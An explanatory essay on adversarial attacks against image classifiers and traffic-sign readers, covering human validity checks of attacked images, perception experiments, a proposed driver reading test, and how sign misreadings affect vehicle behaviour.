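A tester might therefore set ε so low that no permitted change alters the human reading. The two formulas would then agree, but the test would not cover larger changes that also leave the human reading intact, such as a bright sticker in the margin of a sign. The right limit also differs from picture to picture, because turning a 3 into an 8 takes much less paint than turning a 1 into an 8.

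### The model that keeps the old answer

Under the human-reading formula, a model also makes an error when an attacker changes a picture so that people see something new but the model keeps its old answer. Most attack research overlooks this error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) pairs it with the more familiar failure, in which the model is too sensitive and changes its answer although the true class stays the same. In the overlooked failure, the model is too insensitive to change its answer when the true class changes.

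The simplest example is a model that gives the same answer to every picture. It is robust because no attacker can change its answer, but it is useless. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a less trivial case, a model that reads handwritten digits after turning every pixel black or white. This step removes most small changes to the grey levels, which makes the model hard to fool. But someone can draw extra strokes in a grey just below the threshold. A person then sees a 4 instead of a 1, but the model receives the same black-and-white image as before.

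Ignoring part of the input can cause both errors. In another example from Jacobsen and colleagues, the task is to tell whether a point lies on the smaller or the larger of two spheres with the same centre, in a space with 500 dimensions. Their model measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the dimensions, and it still scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a point from the smaller sphere to the larger one along the ignored dimensions without changing the model's answer. The attacker can also move a point around the larger sphere so that more of its distance lies in the ignored dimensions. The model then places the point on the smaller sphere, although it is still on the larger one. An evaluator who tried only one of these attacks would miss the other error.

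In the extended study, Tramèr and colleagues tested the reverse error on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, a program looked for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. All the evaluators agreed on 98 out of 100 untouched digits.

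| Permitted change | People's reading changed | Ordinary model agreed with new reading | Binary-ABS, a defended model, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (about 26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 47% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last two columns cover only the images on which people's reading had changed, so some rows rest on very few images, roughly 21 for the 0.3 limit. Still, all the defended models in the study agreed with people less often than the undefended one did, and models trained against larger changes did worse. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a related tradeoff in one comparison of the final step of an image classifier, where a version that responds less to changes in the image's features resists attacks better but is worse at telling classes apart.

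Tramèr and colleagues tested a model whose designers had proved that it would keep the right label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label for 96 but agreed with the human readings on only 63. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people on just 12%.

Those two agreement rates are almost exactly what one would expect from a model that always gives the original label. People gave a different label to 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so such a model would agree with them on 63% and 12%. The mistake was to treat the original label as the right answer for every picture within the limit. The proof was correct, and the model behaved as the proof guaranteed.

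A model can be in this state and still do well on ordinary tests because test pictures contain shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. Eights use a lot of ink, so in MNIST this number is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, though a poor definition of one, and small changes to individual pixels hardly affect it. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but the models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

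There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to road signs. A change of 0.4 per pixel is large, and a researcher drew the handmade digits specifically to alter their meaning. The two publications also describe overlapping work by the same five people, so they do not independently confirm each other. The researchers chose MNIST because it was then the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. They expected other tasks to show the effect once models became more robust.

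On a road, a car would make the reverse error if it kept reporting 35 after the number on the sign had changed. Whether that is a fault again depends on the reference answer. If a vandal has put up an 85, a car that keeps reporting 35 because of its map is wrong when judged against what a person would read, but right when judged against the legal limit. If a road crew has put up a temporary 25, the car is wrong by both standards. Researchers suspect that some commercial sign readers are hard to attack because they remember a sign once the car has detected it. Such a reader could make the reverse error if the sign changes before the memory expires.

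Borji extends the idea to images altered so heavily that they look like noise to people, while the model keeps its original answer. On MNIST, with a change of up to 0.9 per pixel, a five-step version of the attack preserved the model's original label more than 99% of the time. He puts human accuracy on such images at 0% but describes no test with people. As a practical example, he imagines a green traffic light that blurs in the rain as a driver approaches. The driver becomes uncertain and may slow down, but a car under attack stays confident that the light is green, although it may have turned red. As with the covered sign, this is an error only if "cannot tell" is an allowed answer.

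### How many of a model's failures do people share?

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) checked how people read images from a standard photograph benchmark. It gives the fullest set of numbers for the claim that a person would have been fooled too, though none of the pictures are road signs.

The CIFAR-10 benchmark has 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. The attacker may change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 8. AutoAttack, a set of four attack programs, searches for a change that makes the model wrong. The score is the share of photographs that the model classifies correctly under all four attacks, where the correct answer is the photograph's original label.

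Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained hundreds of models on attacked pictures to learn how robustness grows with computing power and data. Their best model's accuracy was 93.68% on untouched photographs and 73.71% under attack, the latter about 3 percentage points above the previous record. Their formulas predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. They wanted to know whether the limit lay in the models or in the test.

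The model failed on 2,629 attacked photographs. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 each sorted these pictures into the ten classes and marked every answer as low or high confidence. The three people then did the same for the untouched versions. The team called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. Of the pictures, 1,902 were valid and 727 were not.

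The published figures mostly survive a recalculation:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the model got wrong | 10,000 − 7,371 | 2,629 |
| Share of these that were invalid | 727 / 2,629 | 27.7% |
| Score without the invalid pictures | 7,371 / (10,000 − 727) | 79.49% |
| Average person, on the 2,629 | (9,046 − 7,371) / 2,629 | 63.7% |
| Average person, on all 10,000 | published figure | 90.46% |
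| GPT-4, on all 10,000 | (7,371 + 1,160) / 10,000 | 85.31% |

The one discrepancy is a caption in the appendix that gives the invalid share as 27.87%, and it changes nothing.

At most 28% of this model's failures can be excused on the grounds that people were fooled too. In the other 72%, at least one person was confident of the right answer or two of the raters gave it. The researchers describe 39% of the invalid pictures that make up the 28%, or about 284, as deceptive, meaning that most of the people and the model gave the same wrong answer. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object in them. The claim that the machine saw what anyone would see therefore holds for about 284 of 2,629 failures, or 11%.

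These numbers favor the manufacturer's reply partly because Bartoldson and colleagues built an unusually robust model. They cite earlier work showing that attacks on a robust network are more likely to fool people than attacks on an ordinary one. An attacker can fool a weak model with changes that mean nothing to a person, while a strong model may fail only when the picture starts to look like something else. The reply is therefore more plausible for a better system, and a weak system probably shares fewer of its mistakes with people than this one did.

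The 79.49% figure also only approximates the model's score against valid pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 photographs from the test, but an attacker limited to readable changes could have tried those photographs again and perhaps found a different alteration that fooled the model and not people. The score would still be 73.71% if that worked every time, and (7,371 + 727) / 10,000 = 80.98% if it never worked. The true figure lies between the two, if one accepts the panel's judgements and the strength of AutoAttack.

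Nobody looked at the attacked versions of the 7,371 photographs on which the model kept the original label. Some of those may also have changed for people, in which case the model was wrong, by the human reading, to keep the label. If this had happened on 2% of them, or 147 pictures, the score would drop from 79.49% to 77.90%. Applying the human reading only to the model's failures can therefore raise its score but never lower it.

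### The panel and its rule

The researchers made the rule for validity lenient because they did not want to throw out pictures that people could recognise. They also found that people who lacked confidence were often right. But under this rule, a picture of a horse oddly counts as valid even if two people confidently see a dog and only one confidently sees a horse. A majority rule would have put more than 727 pictures in the invalid group, which would help the manufacturer.

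Chance plays a smaller role. If all four raters picked one of ten classes at random, at least two would hit the original label about 5% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052

So a few unreadable pictures probably passed as valid by luck, and more if a lucky guesser was also confident.

Although the panel was meant to represent human vision for comparison with a machine, including GPT-4 on it could not have inflated the count of 727 invalid pictures. Under this rule, GPT-4's vote can make a picture valid, by agreeing with one unconfident person, but can never make one invalid. GPT-4 found the right class in 44% of the pictures, against about 64% for the average person.

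Some of the 727 pictures may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The average person scored 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the untouched versions. If that means percentage points, people got about 11% of the untouched pictures wrong, or nearly 300. The model's score of 93.68% on untouched photographs implies that it also got 632 of them wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the invalid pictures to the attack, and the before-and-after images support this for many of them, but the count does not separate those from photographs that were poor to start with.

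The three human labelers are the weakest part of the study, as the researchers acknowledge. They belonged to the team, knew CIFAR-10 well, and knew that the pictures had been altered. They worked at home or in the office with as much time as they liked. Each labeled 5,258 pictures in batches of 100 and could see a score after each batch. Their situation was quite different from that of a careful observer on the road, who comes to a sign without warning and has little time to read it. Some of these conditions would make the labelers more accurate than drivers, but a blurry 32-pixel thumbnail is harder to read than a road sign, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

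The estimate that people would score about 90% needs similar care, because it assumes that they would have been right on all 7,371 pictures that the model got right. The attacks were also aimed at the model and not at people, as the researchers note, so the figure does not show how people would do against an attack designed for them. The estimate is close to the 90% at which models would level off according to the formulas. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimate is based on one model's failures, and another model would have produced different pictures to judge.

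### Scores and human checks since 2024

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a widely used ranking of publicly available models on this test. Its table lists the Livermore model first, at 73.71%. In 2021, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* put the leading scores at around 60% of the baseline. A higher score than Livermore's may exist, because the table's newest entries date from 2024 and it omits a few models from the full leaderboard.

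Changing the attack can easily produce a higher robustness figure. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a modification that raised the same Livermore model's accuracy under attack from 76.36% to 78.21%, but the test used a single attack run for 50 steps, not AutoAttack. In the RobustBench table, a MeanSparse model with the same architecture ranks second at 73.10%, slightly below the original. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the manufacturer also names the attack and the reference answer.

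Researchers have also criticised AutoAttack itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work that found its changes alter images significantly and are easy to detect. This criticism is about how visible the changes are and doesn't show that the pictures are invalid, because a person may notice something wrong with a picture and still see a horse.

Nobody appears to have repeated the CIFAR-10 panel with more people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a later human check on different pictures and a different attack, which laid geometric masks over photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. Six people sorted 25 pictures at each level of difficulty, with no time limit, and averaged more than 93% correct at every level. The paper concludes that the altered pictures were still valid. That sample is too small to establish a precise error rate,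 but the result suggests that the share of invalid pictures depends heavily on the attack, and that the 727 from CIFAR-10 can't be used as a general allowance for human error.

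## Measuring whether a careful person is misled

A researcher can find out whether people misread a taped speed sign by showing it to drivers and recording what they read. Neither side did this in the dispute between McAfee and Mobileye. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on how people see altered images, and either side could cite them, but most did not test whether people misread a sign.

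It helps to ask separately whether a driver reads the sign correctly, notices the tampering, and expects the machine to misread it. A driver can correctly read 35, overlook the tape, and assume that the camera reads 35 too. Only the driver's reading bears on the claim that the sign would have fooled a person. Whether drivers expect the machine's error matters to a different defense of the system, that the driver is there to correct it, because people who expect no error have less reason to watch for one.

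### Seconds on the road and milliseconds in the laboratory

The federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, which sets the American standards for road signs, recommends at least one inch of letter height for every 30 feet of reading distance. The numerals on a speed limit sign for ordinary roads are about 10 inches high. For a driver at 35 mph, this gives

- reading distance = 10 × 30 = 300 feet
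- speed = 35 × 5,280 / 3,600 = 51.3 feet per second
- reading time = 300 / 51.3 = 5.8 seconds

Drivers don't look at a sign for all of that time, and people with sharp eyes can start reading it earlier. But even a driver who glances at the sign once, for half a second, sees it for much longer than people saw the images in the best-known laboratory study.

In that study, by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. The driver's 5.8 seconds is 80 to 90 times as long. Ten random black-and-white patterns followed each picture to cut short further processing of it, and participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

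The researchers had altered the pictures to make ten image classifiers give the wrong answer, after blurring the classifiers' input in the way the human eye does. To check whether people were just struggling with damaged pictures, they also showed pictures with the same alteration added upside down. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down controls. In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane, altered to look more like a dog to a classifier, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". On average, people picked the attacker's intended answer significantly more often than chance in all three kinds of session, which used pets, vegetables, or spiders and snakes. The bias was significant among the quicker answers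 but not among the slower ones.

Elsayed and colleagues offer little evidence that people with no time limit generally still saw the original class. They mostly invite readers to look at the printed examples, though they also surveyed 13 participants by email about one picture, a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. They note an exception, a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog and became more doglike when altered, even on a long look. A 3 already looks similar to an 8, so the general result gives little assurance about a 35 road sign altered with tape.

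Size also complicates the comparison. The laboratory pictures filled about 14 degrees of the viewer's visual field, whereas a 10-inch numeral 300 feet away fills about 0.16 degrees. To look that small on the laboratory screen, the numeral would have to be 1.7 mm tall. Drivers have far more time to look than the participants had, but the numeral is at first so small that a narrowed gap in a 3 may be hard to see.

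*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect its title describes. It continues the earlier study rather than independently checking it, since all seven of that study's researchers are among its authors. Influencing perception is also a weaker effect than causing a misreading. An experiment can detect an influence if people choose "cat" 55 times in 100 when guessing would give 50, but a driver who reads a 35 sign with slightly less confidence has still read it correctly.

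*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) studies artificial neural networks (ANNs) that have been "robustified", or trained to resist attacks. It reports that small image changes designed with these networks can "strongly and precisely" alter the category that people see, while small changes designed with ordinary networks cannot. A "wormhole" is a small change in pixels that makes the viewer see something quite different. The paper describes its estimates as lower bounds because its models of human vision are imperfect, and it leaves open whether every picture has a wormhole.

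This result is the best laboratory evidence that a small alteration could mislead both a person and a machine. It also fits the Livermore study's suggestion that attacks on robust models are more likely to fool people. But the classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues attacked with stickers were not trained to be robust, so the result gives no reason to expect people to misread their stop sign. The result also concerns categories of objects, so a test of the taped sign would still have to show people digits at driving distance for several seconds.

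### Guessing what the machine answered

Another group of experiments seems to help manufacturers more. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight experiments with about 1,800 online participants, who were told about a machine that names what is in a picture and "sometimes gives surprising answers". In most of the experiments, participants had to guess the machine's answer. In one, they saw 48 odd patterns that a network had confidently labeled as objects, and for each they chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of participants still did better than chance.

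Zhou and Firestone give the example of a 45 on a speed sign that an attacker alters so that a car reads 75, and one of their experiments comes close to this case. They showed people 100 handwritten digits that other researchers had altered until a network misread them, and asked which digit the machine had seen. Of the participants, 89% did better than chance. But the original digit was not among the choices, so a person who plainly saw a 4 had to name something else. The design can therefore reveal a faint resemblance to another digit, but it cannot measure how many people would misread the 4. The researchers who altered the digits had reported that the changes did not affect how people read them.

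Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), went back to the same data. They objected to counting the people who beat chance, because someone who agrees with the machine on 2 pictures out of 48 counts as much as someone who agrees on all 48. By that method, they calculate, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. They reported the average share of pictures on which people and machine agreed:

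| Experiment by Zhou and Firestone | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Odd patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Altered digits, 9 choices | 89% | 16% | 11% |

With 48 labels, none of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment agreed with the machine on even half the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments because they suspected that people were using rough cues such as colour to rule out silly answers. The network had labelled one picture, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. The team showed ten such pictures to 200 people, each with four possible labels. For half the participants, the three alternatives to the network's label were random. For the others, they were objects that shared the picture's obvious features, which for the volcano were a lighter,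 a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, while guessing would give 25%. In a further experiment, the team chose pictures on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. When the alternatives were similar, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than they would have by guessing.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this. They doubted that people recognised the objects, and distinguished looking like a thing from looking to *be* that thing, as a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. They also conjectured that an altered image will tend to look to people like the attacker's target if the changes are visible, if they work from many angles and on many systems, and if the system under attack is as accurate as people. A manufacturer could cite this conjecture, and physical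 attacks on signs often meet its first two conditions. Dujmović's results count against it, but most of the pictures tested were abstract patterns, not altered versions of real objects, so it might still hold for signs. Even then, a driver would not necessarily read a taped 3 that resembles an 8 as an 8.

Overall accuracy can hide the same kind of difference. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recommend comparing people and machines image by image, using a measure called error consistency. If a camera misreads signs 1 to 5 out of ten and people misread signs 6 to 10, both score 50% but never misread the same sign. So even if a manufacturer's camera reads defaced signs as accurately as people do, that does not show that people would have misread the sign it got wrong. Wichmann and Geirhos also conclude that current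 networks are promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition, which is a reason not to substitute a neural network for human readers.

### What researchers have asked drivers

Several studies of altered signs have included drivers, but these mostly examine what people expect of the machine. Zhang, Chen and Xiong, in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), surveyed 100 American car owners online. They saw a clean stop sign and an altered one, and a clean road and one with a dirty-looking patch designed to mislead lane-keeping software. They rated statements such as "I think this image shows a STOP sign" on a scale from 1 to 7, and then rated whether the AI in an automated car would also recognise the sign.

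People gave the altered pictures lower ratings than the clean ones, but they may still have read them correctly. Someone who answers 5 instead of 7 may have read STOP and only found the colours odd. People trusted the AI less than themselves. Still, their average rating of it on the altered pictures was above the midpoint of 4, although both attacks had worked against such systems in earlier research.

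Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives of about 11 seconds. In one, the car failed to recognise the altered stop sign and overshot it. Of the 57 people who saw this drive, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned that something was wrong with the sign. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human drivers overshoot stop signs so often that the participants may not have seen it as a violation. They also concede that the sign's size and distance in the video may have hidden the alteration.

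In the other video, the car swerved at the dirty patch and hit a truck. Of the 43 people who saw it, 28 blamed an error or confusion in the AI. Several mistook the patch for ice or water. On average, participants did not believe that an attack caused either situation. Anyone who blamed black ice for the swerve had noticed something on the road but misjudged its cause, so noticing a mark is also different from recognising an attack.

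The earlier stop-sign study that Zhang and colleagues cite is *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 281 people through a university, with an average age of about 21, and kept the 205 who passed two attention checks. Participants rated a normal stop sign and one altered by the method of Eykholt and colleagues, without being told that anyone had tampered with it. They correctly expected the altered sign to be harder for an AI but still overestimated the AI, which had never classified that image correctly in the earlier research.

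Garcia, Chen and colleagues extended this to 11 kinds of sign, including speed limits, in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (2025). They recruited 230 licensed drivers and used 22 photographs, each in four versions: the original, one with an almost invisible change, one with a visible physical-style attack, and one with the pixels scrambled. The participants again overestimated how well the AI would do on the attacked images.

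Although this study included speed limit signs, it can't settle Mobileye's claim. The statements always named the correct kind of sign, as in "I think this image shows a 'stop' sign". Garcia and colleagues did not ask for the number, and a person who took a 35 for an 85 would still agree that the picture showed a speed limit sign.

No published experiment seems to have tested what number drivers read on an altered speed limit sign in conditions resembling real driving. Such an experiment may exist in a road safety journal or a manufacturer's files, but neither side in the 2020 dispute cited one.

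More recent work on driver awareness uses driving simulators. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues studied whether explanations help people understand such attacks and take over from a self-driving car that can hand back control. A similar simulator could also show drivers a taped sign and record what they read.

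### How visible the changes are

Whether people notice a change depends heavily on its size. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one untouched and the others with every colour value changed by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most of the changes of up to 4 and over 80% of the changes of up to 8.

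Four fifths of the pictures were altered, so someone who always answered "altered" would have been right 80% of the time. The low detection rate for the smallest changes shows that people were not doing this. But the researchers had shown them examples first, so they knew what to look for. Drivers who aren't expecting alterations would probably notice less.

Redgrave and Czajka did not ask which bird was in the picture, so their result does not show whether people misread it. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the changes went up to 32 on the same scale for most pictures. People could easily see these changes on the screen, but viewers who had time generally still named the right animal. Since people can notice a change and still read a picture correctly, showing that an attacker's stickers were conspicuous does not support a manufacturer's claim about human error.

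| Study | Reads the sign or picture correctly | Notices the change | Foresees the machine's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Yes, but for well under a tenth of a second | No question on this | No question on this |
| Zhou and Firestone | One experiment, with no option to reject every label | No question on this | The main question |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ratings only | Partly, through the videos | Yes |
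| Garcia and colleagues, stop sign | Ratings only | No question on this | Yes |
| Garcia and colleagues, 11 signs | Ratings of the kind of sign, not the number | No question on this | Yes |
| Redgrave and Czajka | No question on this | The main question | No question on this |

### A reading test for an altered sign

The gaps in these studies suggest how to build a proper test. A manufacturer, regulator or research group could carry out the steps below, which are for a speed limit sign.

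1. **Use the sign that fooled the camera.** Film the actual object in the same light and from the same lane. If the camera misread both a version with four stickers and one with a single strip of tape, test each version separately.
2. **Recruit drivers who do not know the purpose.** Ask them, for example, to watch a drive and report the signs they pass. The three human labelers in the Livermore study knew that someone had altered their pictures, and so did the people who judged the birds.
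3. **Match the distance and the time.** Let the sign grow as it would at 35 mph, from 300 feet away until the car passes it, with no pause and no replay. To keep the numerals at a realistic size without losing detail, seat people well back from the screen. At 3 metres, a numeral seen from 300 feet should be about 8 mm tall.
4. **Ask for the number before offering any.** The first question should be "What did the sign say?", and "I couldn't read it" should count as an answer. Only then show a list of limits, including 35, 45, 55 and 85, and ask people to choose.
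5. **Include unaltered signs.** Give some drivers the same film with a clean 35 and others with a real 85. The clean sign shows how often people make mistakes without any tape, and the real 85 shows whether they would report so odd a number if they saw it.
6. **Show the sign both with and without the road.** On a city street, some people will answer 35 because it seems likely and not because they made out the digits.
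7. **Leave the other questions until last.** Once people have given the number, ask whether anything about the sign looked unusual, and after that what they think a car's camera would read. Asking earlier would give away the purpose.

The order in step 4 matters because, in the volcano case, changing only the wrong answers on the list raised agreement with the machine from 28.5% to 49.8%. Offering drivers a choice between 35 and 85 would suggest 85 to people who might never have thought of it, and offering 85 alongside absurd limits such as 3 mph would push people towards it.

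In step 6, the cropped sign tests only reading, so it is the fair comparison with a camera that only transcribes. The full scene is closer to testing what a driver would believe about the limit. If many people read 85 on the cropped sign but report 35 in the full scene, the manufacturer can reasonably argue that the digits also fool people, while a critic can reasonably argue that drivers on the road would not be misled about the limit.

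The tester should compare misreadings of the taped sign with misreadings of the clean one, because drivers make some mistakes even without the tape. Suppose 9 of 60 drivers (15%) misread the taped sign and 3 of 60 (5%) misread the clean one. The tape then accounts for about 10 percentage points. The tester should also record the distance at which each driver gives an answer, because someone who first sees 85 and corrects it to 35 at 100 feet still has about two seconds before reaching the sign.

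### What 60 correct readings prove

Suppose a critic runs this test with 60 drivers and all of them read the taped sign as 35. It would be tempting to say that people do not misread it. But if the true misreading rate is p, the chance that 60 independent drivers all read the sign correctly is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

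(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

A true error rate of about 5% is therefore still possible. A shortcut that gives nearly the same answer is to take 3/n as the rough upper limit when none of n people make an error, which here is 3/60 = 5%. On a road that 10,000 drivers use each day, a 5% rate would mean 500 misreadings a day.

The result would still be enough to reject the claim that a careful person would have misread the sign, since at most about one driver in twenty would misread it. Showing that hardly anyone is misled requires a larger sample. To bring the upper limit below 1%, a tester needs 299 drivers and no misreadings.

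The calculation assumes each driver gives one reading. Six drivers who each read the sign ten times cannot be counted as 60 drivers, because someone with poor eyesight is likely to make the same mistake every time. The limit also holds only for people like those in the sample. Students of about 21 probably see better at a distance than many older drivers, so their perfect score would not rule out a higher error rate on the road.

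Paying participants would cost little. Zhang and colleagues paid each person $2 for a survey that took most people about ten minutes, and at that rate 299 readers would cost $598. However, controlling the viewing distance would take more effort than an online survey, and the unaltered control signs would need separate readers.

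## Following a misread sign through to what the vehicle does

Even if most people in a reading test saw 85 on an altered sign, few would speed up to 85 on a residential street, where the driveways, parked cars and pace of traffic all suggest a much lower limit. A careful driver relies on the road, the traffic and general knowledge as well as the sign, and so can misread the digits and still drive at a sensible speed.

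Misreading a sign and acting on it therefore need separate tests. A manufacturer that proves people would have misread the sign has dealt only with the reading. Between the camera's reading and the car's movement there are several places where a system could do what the careful driver does:

1. The camera reads the sign.
2. Software tracks the sign over several pictures, called frames, and settles on one number.
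3. The system may compare that number with a map.
4. The system chooses a target speed, or offers one to the driver.
5. The cruise control accelerates or brakes towards the target.
6. The driver, if there is one, can override it.

If a car misreads a 35 mph sign as 85, its speed changes only if the misreading gets through the first five steps. In McAfee's test of the taped sign, the misreading got through, and the tester then braked.

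### The camera and the frames that follow

The camera could stop the error by reading the digits correctly or by reporting that it is unsure. The second option depends on how a model's confidence behaves as the car approaches an altered sign. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, measured this for stop signs at NIST, the American government's standards institute. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph and averaged the confidence of five object-detection models that the sign was there. The average had to reach 0.75 while the car still had room for a comfortable stop. They calculated that distance in metres as

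stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car needs about 26 metres. On wet asphalt with f = 0.25 it needs 51.

| Simulated approach | Average confidence at the dry stopping distance | Distance at which confidence became reliable |
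|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sign, clear weather | Above 0.75 | Before the stopping distance |
| Altered sign, clear weather | About 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, low sun ahead | About 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog and low sun | About 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

The alteration changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. In clear weather it made average confidence fall from 0.65 to 0.15 as the car came closer, then rise, fall and rise again. The researchers describe the third case as severe glare, but they set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun would cause no glare, so the case is closer to a test at dusk. Fog also lowered confidence in their runs with unaltered signs, so the last row does not isolate the effect of the alteration.

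Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that these are general-purpose models in a simulator that does not produce realistic images. In two checks with a real car, a person stood partly in front of an ordinary stop sign. At 25 mph, the models detected the sign with almost no confidence at the stopping distance of 19 metres. The researchers add that perception is only one of the systems that determine whether the car stops safely.

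A speed sign reader could report nothing when its confidence is unstable, but it would then miss more signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system for construction zones that combines readings over a window of frames and prioritizes correct readings. In about 35 minutes of driving, it passed 39 signs for 25 or 55 mph. It read 21 of them, all correctly, and missed 18 because its predictions were unstable in conditions such as night rain and heavy fog. With no errors in 21 readings, a true error rate of up to 13% is still possible at 95% confidence.

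Combining frames removes errors that come and go, such as a reflection that briefly hides a digit, but a strip of tape on the sign appears in every frame. McAfee's 58% was the share of whole runs in which the camera reported 85, so any tracking the camera used did not remove the error in those runs.

### What four commercial cars did

The best evidence on commercial cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented at NDSS 2025, a computer security conference. They borrowed or rented four cars of recent model years from leading brands and drove them at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking structure. The signs carried patterns from three earlier studies, all designed to keep a car from detecting the sign.

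Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two worked every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original studies reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to other models. This counts in the manufacturers' favour, although three runs per combination, at walking or jogging pace on a sunny afternoon, cannot establish a rate for ordinary roads. Wang and colleagues also did not test attacks meant to make a car misread one speed limit as another, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often a car would read 35 as 85.

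The researchers tested how long the cars retain a sign after it disappears. They showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Even after a minute, three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. The fourth no longer did after 20 seconds.

This memory makes a real sign hard to hide but a false one easy to plant, since one detection is enough for the car. If an attack has probability x of working in each of m separate time windows, and the windows are independent, then

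- chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ
- chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and five windows, the hiding attack works 3% of the time and the planted sign 97%.

If a car sometimes reads a 35 sign as 85, the outcome depends on whether it keeps its first reading or replaces it with later ones. Wang and colleagues raise this question but leave it for future work. All three cars that read speed limits showed the new limit only as they passed the sign, so their designers could have made them rely on the closest view. That would probably help when tape makes a 3 look like an 8, because the gaps that distinguish the two digits are easiest to see close up.

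### How believable an 85 is

Suppose the camera reads the sign as 85. The probability that the limit really is 85 depends on the camera's error rate and on how common that limit is on such roads. For illustration, suppose that 1 in 100,000 streets that look like this one has an 85 limit and the rest have 35, and that the camera always reads a real 85 correctly but misreads a 35 as 85 once in 1,000 times.

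Among 10 million such streets, 100 have an 85 limit, and the camera reports 85 on all of them. The other 9,999,900 have a limit of 35, and the camera reports 85 on about 10,000. So only 100 of about 10,100 reports are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(limit is 85 | camera reads 85) = (0.00001 × 1) / (0.00001 × 1 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0099

When the camera reads 85 on these streets, it is right about 1% of the time, even though it misreads only 1 in 1,000 clean 35 signs as 85. Real 85 signs are so rare there that the misreadings outnumber them a hundred to one.

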